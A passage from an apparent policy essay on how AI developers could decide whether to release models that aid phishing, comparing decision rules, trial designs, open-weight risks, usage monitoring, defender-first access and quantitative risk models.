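Model A helps defenders more than attackers. It triples compromises against the old defence, while the new defence cuts them to a quarter, so the ratio favours release. But 70% of companies don't have the new defence yet, so releasing the model now would more than double compromises overall. Late adoption is the usual objection to counting on defensive benefits. The expected-compromises rule accounts for it, and would allow release once 80% of companies had the new defence.

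Model B has little effect on either side, but the ratio rule would still restrict it because attackers gain 10% and defenders only 2%. A ratio ignores the size of the effects, so it can block a model with little effect and pass one that greatly helps both sides.

Model C looks acceptable under the first two rules. Its weakness is that the new defence works well against old attacks but hardly at all against new ones, which only the fourth cell reveals. Multiplying the separate effects gives a predicted 100 × 1.8 ÷ 2 = 90 compromises a month with the new defence everywhere, but the trial had 170.

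The expected-compromises rule is the best of the three because it uses the real level of coverage and is the only one that includes how well the new attack works against the new defence. But it requires a forecast of how quickly companies will adopt the defence, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to be optimistic. A safer version treats a mailbox as protected only if the defence covers it on the day of the decision.

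Attacker uplift is more useful as a first check, provided it uses the same 20% limit. If the new model raises compromises by less than 20% against the old defence, the increase will also stay below 20% when some companies switch to a new defence, as long as the new defence stops the new attacks at least as well as the old one does. Model B would pass this check, and A and C would go on to the full trial. The developer could then release many models after testing only the attackers' side.

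### When the trial can't settle it

In the previous section's trial of realistic size, the best estimate was 25% more compromises once both sides had the new model, with an interval from 23% fewer to twice as many. A 20% limit on the increase lies well inside that interval, so the decision depends on whether releasing the model requires evidence that the increase is below the limit, or blocking it requires evidence that the increase is above.

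OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. That is sensible for biological weapons, but for phishing it would restrict nearly every model, because ruling out a 20% increase in something as rare as a compromise takes a very large trial. The opposite rule, releasing every model unless someone proves it does harm, would let through a model that doubles compromises.

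A reasonable compromise is to require more certainty when a mistake is harder to reverse. A developer that can withdraw a model could rely on the best estimate and keep measuring after release. A developer that plans to publish the weights should show that even the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty interval is within the limit.

The developer should also compare releasing the model with withholding it. The situation today is only a rough guide to what would happen if the model were withheld. If a rival will publish an equally capable open-weight model in six months, withholding Model A prevents at most six months of extra compromises, about 800 in this example.

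### Open weights, general access and defenders first

Developers can't take back published weights, and users can remove a model's safeguards, so the trial should use a version without safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly recommends testing a model with the access attackers will have, including further training if its weights will be public. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the aim of not underestimating a model's full capabilities as a feature that developers' policies share.

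The forecast also has to cover several years, since attackers will keep improving their tools around the model. Defenders gain a permanent benefit too, because a hospital, for example, can run an open-weight model on its own computers to screen its mail without sending patients' messages to another company.

When the public can use a model through a website or programming interface, the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. According to the commentary on OpenAI's framework, this makes cyber misuse of such models relatively low-stakes, since small-scale misuse will probably be discovered before large-scale misuse occurs. This argument is less convincing for phishing, because the developer may see only ordinary-looking requests for emails and never learn about the thefts.

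Refusals can't solve this problem, because an honest invoice notice and a fraudulent one can have the same text. OpenAI also lists usage monitoring and trust-based access as possible safeguards. For phishing, monitoring could flag accounts that research hundreds of strangers and write to each under a different invented name. Recruiters and salespeople also write to many strangers, so the monitor needs a measured false alarm rate, as a mail filter does.

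Trial organisers can test monitoring by leaving it on. If a tester could send 1,000 emails a day for 20 working days but the developer closes the account after two days, output falls from 20,000 emails to 2,000. Testers should be free to open new accounts, as criminals would, or the result will make monitoring look more effective than it is.

The third option is to give the model to defenders first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI currently gives defenders an advantage that may not last. It proposes that governments and developers use this "defender's window" to give defenders advanced AI, so they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same capabilities. A software patch can't stop employees from falling for phishing, but a mail provider with early access could improve a filter that protects millions of them.

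Early access would work well for Model A:

| Companies covered by the new defence | Compromises per month, defenders only | Compromises per month, after general release |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 300 |
| 30% | 78 | 233 |
| 80% | 40 | 120 |
| 100% | 25 | 75 |

If coverage grew by ten percentage points a month, the developer would have to wait eight months to stay within the 20% limit. A fixed three-month wait would be too short, so the developer should release the model when coverage is high enough rather than on a set date.

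One difficulty with this approach is that, at every level of coverage in the table, general release results in three times as many compromises as keeping the model limited to defenders. If phishing were the only concern, nobody else should ever get Model A. The case for eventually releasing it depends on its benefits to other users and on the likelihood that attackers will get a similar model anyway.

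For Model C, giving defenders a head start would achieve little, because general release would lead to 170 compromises a month even if every company had the new defence. The developer would need to wait for a better defence, and would know this only if it had tested the new attack against the new defence.

Each additional partner given early access could leak the model or have an account stolen. Early access may also favour large companies. A few big mail providers would be the best first partners, since they protect many small firms that could not run the model themselves.

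### Trials take longer than releases

A trial with several rounds, thousands of recipients and an ethics review could easily take longer than the time between two model releases. OpenAI handles a similar problem by running quick automated tests on every model covered by its *Preparedness Framework* and using slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, to check the results of those tests. Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months instead of with each release, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

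A developer could screen every model by rating its phishing emails and measuring the human time each one takes, and run a crossed trial perhaps once a year. A model that wrote more convincing emails or needed much less human help would get its own trial before general release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes release reviews that could include a phishing trial. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, models go from research to employee use and then to public release, and must pass a safety review before each move. Outside parties also test the most capable models and their protections against misuse. The phishing trial would fit between employee use and public release, when the model is finished but not yet public.

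OpenAI has also held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards. Companies can therefore delay a release when they consider the reason serious enough. If a developer can't delay, it could release the model with limits on automated sending and lift them if the trial goes well.

### From test scores to estimates of harm

Quantitative risk models offer a faster way to estimate harm than running a trial. Murray and colleagues, who work with the nonprofit SaferAI, built their nine cyber models in four steps:

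1. They divided an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.
2. They estimated each factor without AI help, such as the number of attackers and the chance that an attempt succeeds.
3. Human experts and language models playing experts judged how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.
4. A computer drew random values from the range of estimates for each factor, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The results form a range of possible yearly damage.

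This links a test score to an amount of money. A regulator could also choose the largest acceptable increase in damage and find the score at which the model predicts that increase. That would give thresholds a clearer basis than phrases such as "reasonably hardened targets".

The third step is the weak one for phishing because the team had only tests of hacking skill to work from, and a model that gets better at solving security puzzles won't necessarily get better at deceiving an accountant. If the experts misjudge how the two skills are related, repeating the calculation thousands of times won't correct the error.

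Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of each event depends on other events and update the probabilities as evidence arrives. That suits phishing, where the factors depend on one another. But without measurements, a network still depends on expert guesses.

Trials could provide some of those measurements, but how much they help depends on the question. Suppose each of Murray's four factors (the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success) is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of four. A trial that measured the chance of success to within 20% would reduce this only to a factor of about 3.4. Measuring attempts per attacker to within 20% as well would reduce it to about 2.8, because the number of attackers and the damage per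 success would each still be uncertain by a factor of two.

Estimating the percentage change in damage instead of the total avoids much of this uncertainty in a release decision. If the new model doesn't change the number of attackers or the damage per successful attack, those two factors cancel out, leaving only the two that the trial measured. If the model attracts new criminals or helps criminals find richer victims, the estimate should include those changes too, and for now only experts' judgment is available to estimate them.

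Developers could gradually replace the experts' guesses by recording scores on cheap tests for every model that goes through a full trial. After several trials, they could check whether models with higher scores also had more compromises in the trials. Three or four models would give only a rough relationship, and it might not hold for a model that works in a new way. But it would at least be based on trials with people who received phishing emails and defences meant to stop those emails.
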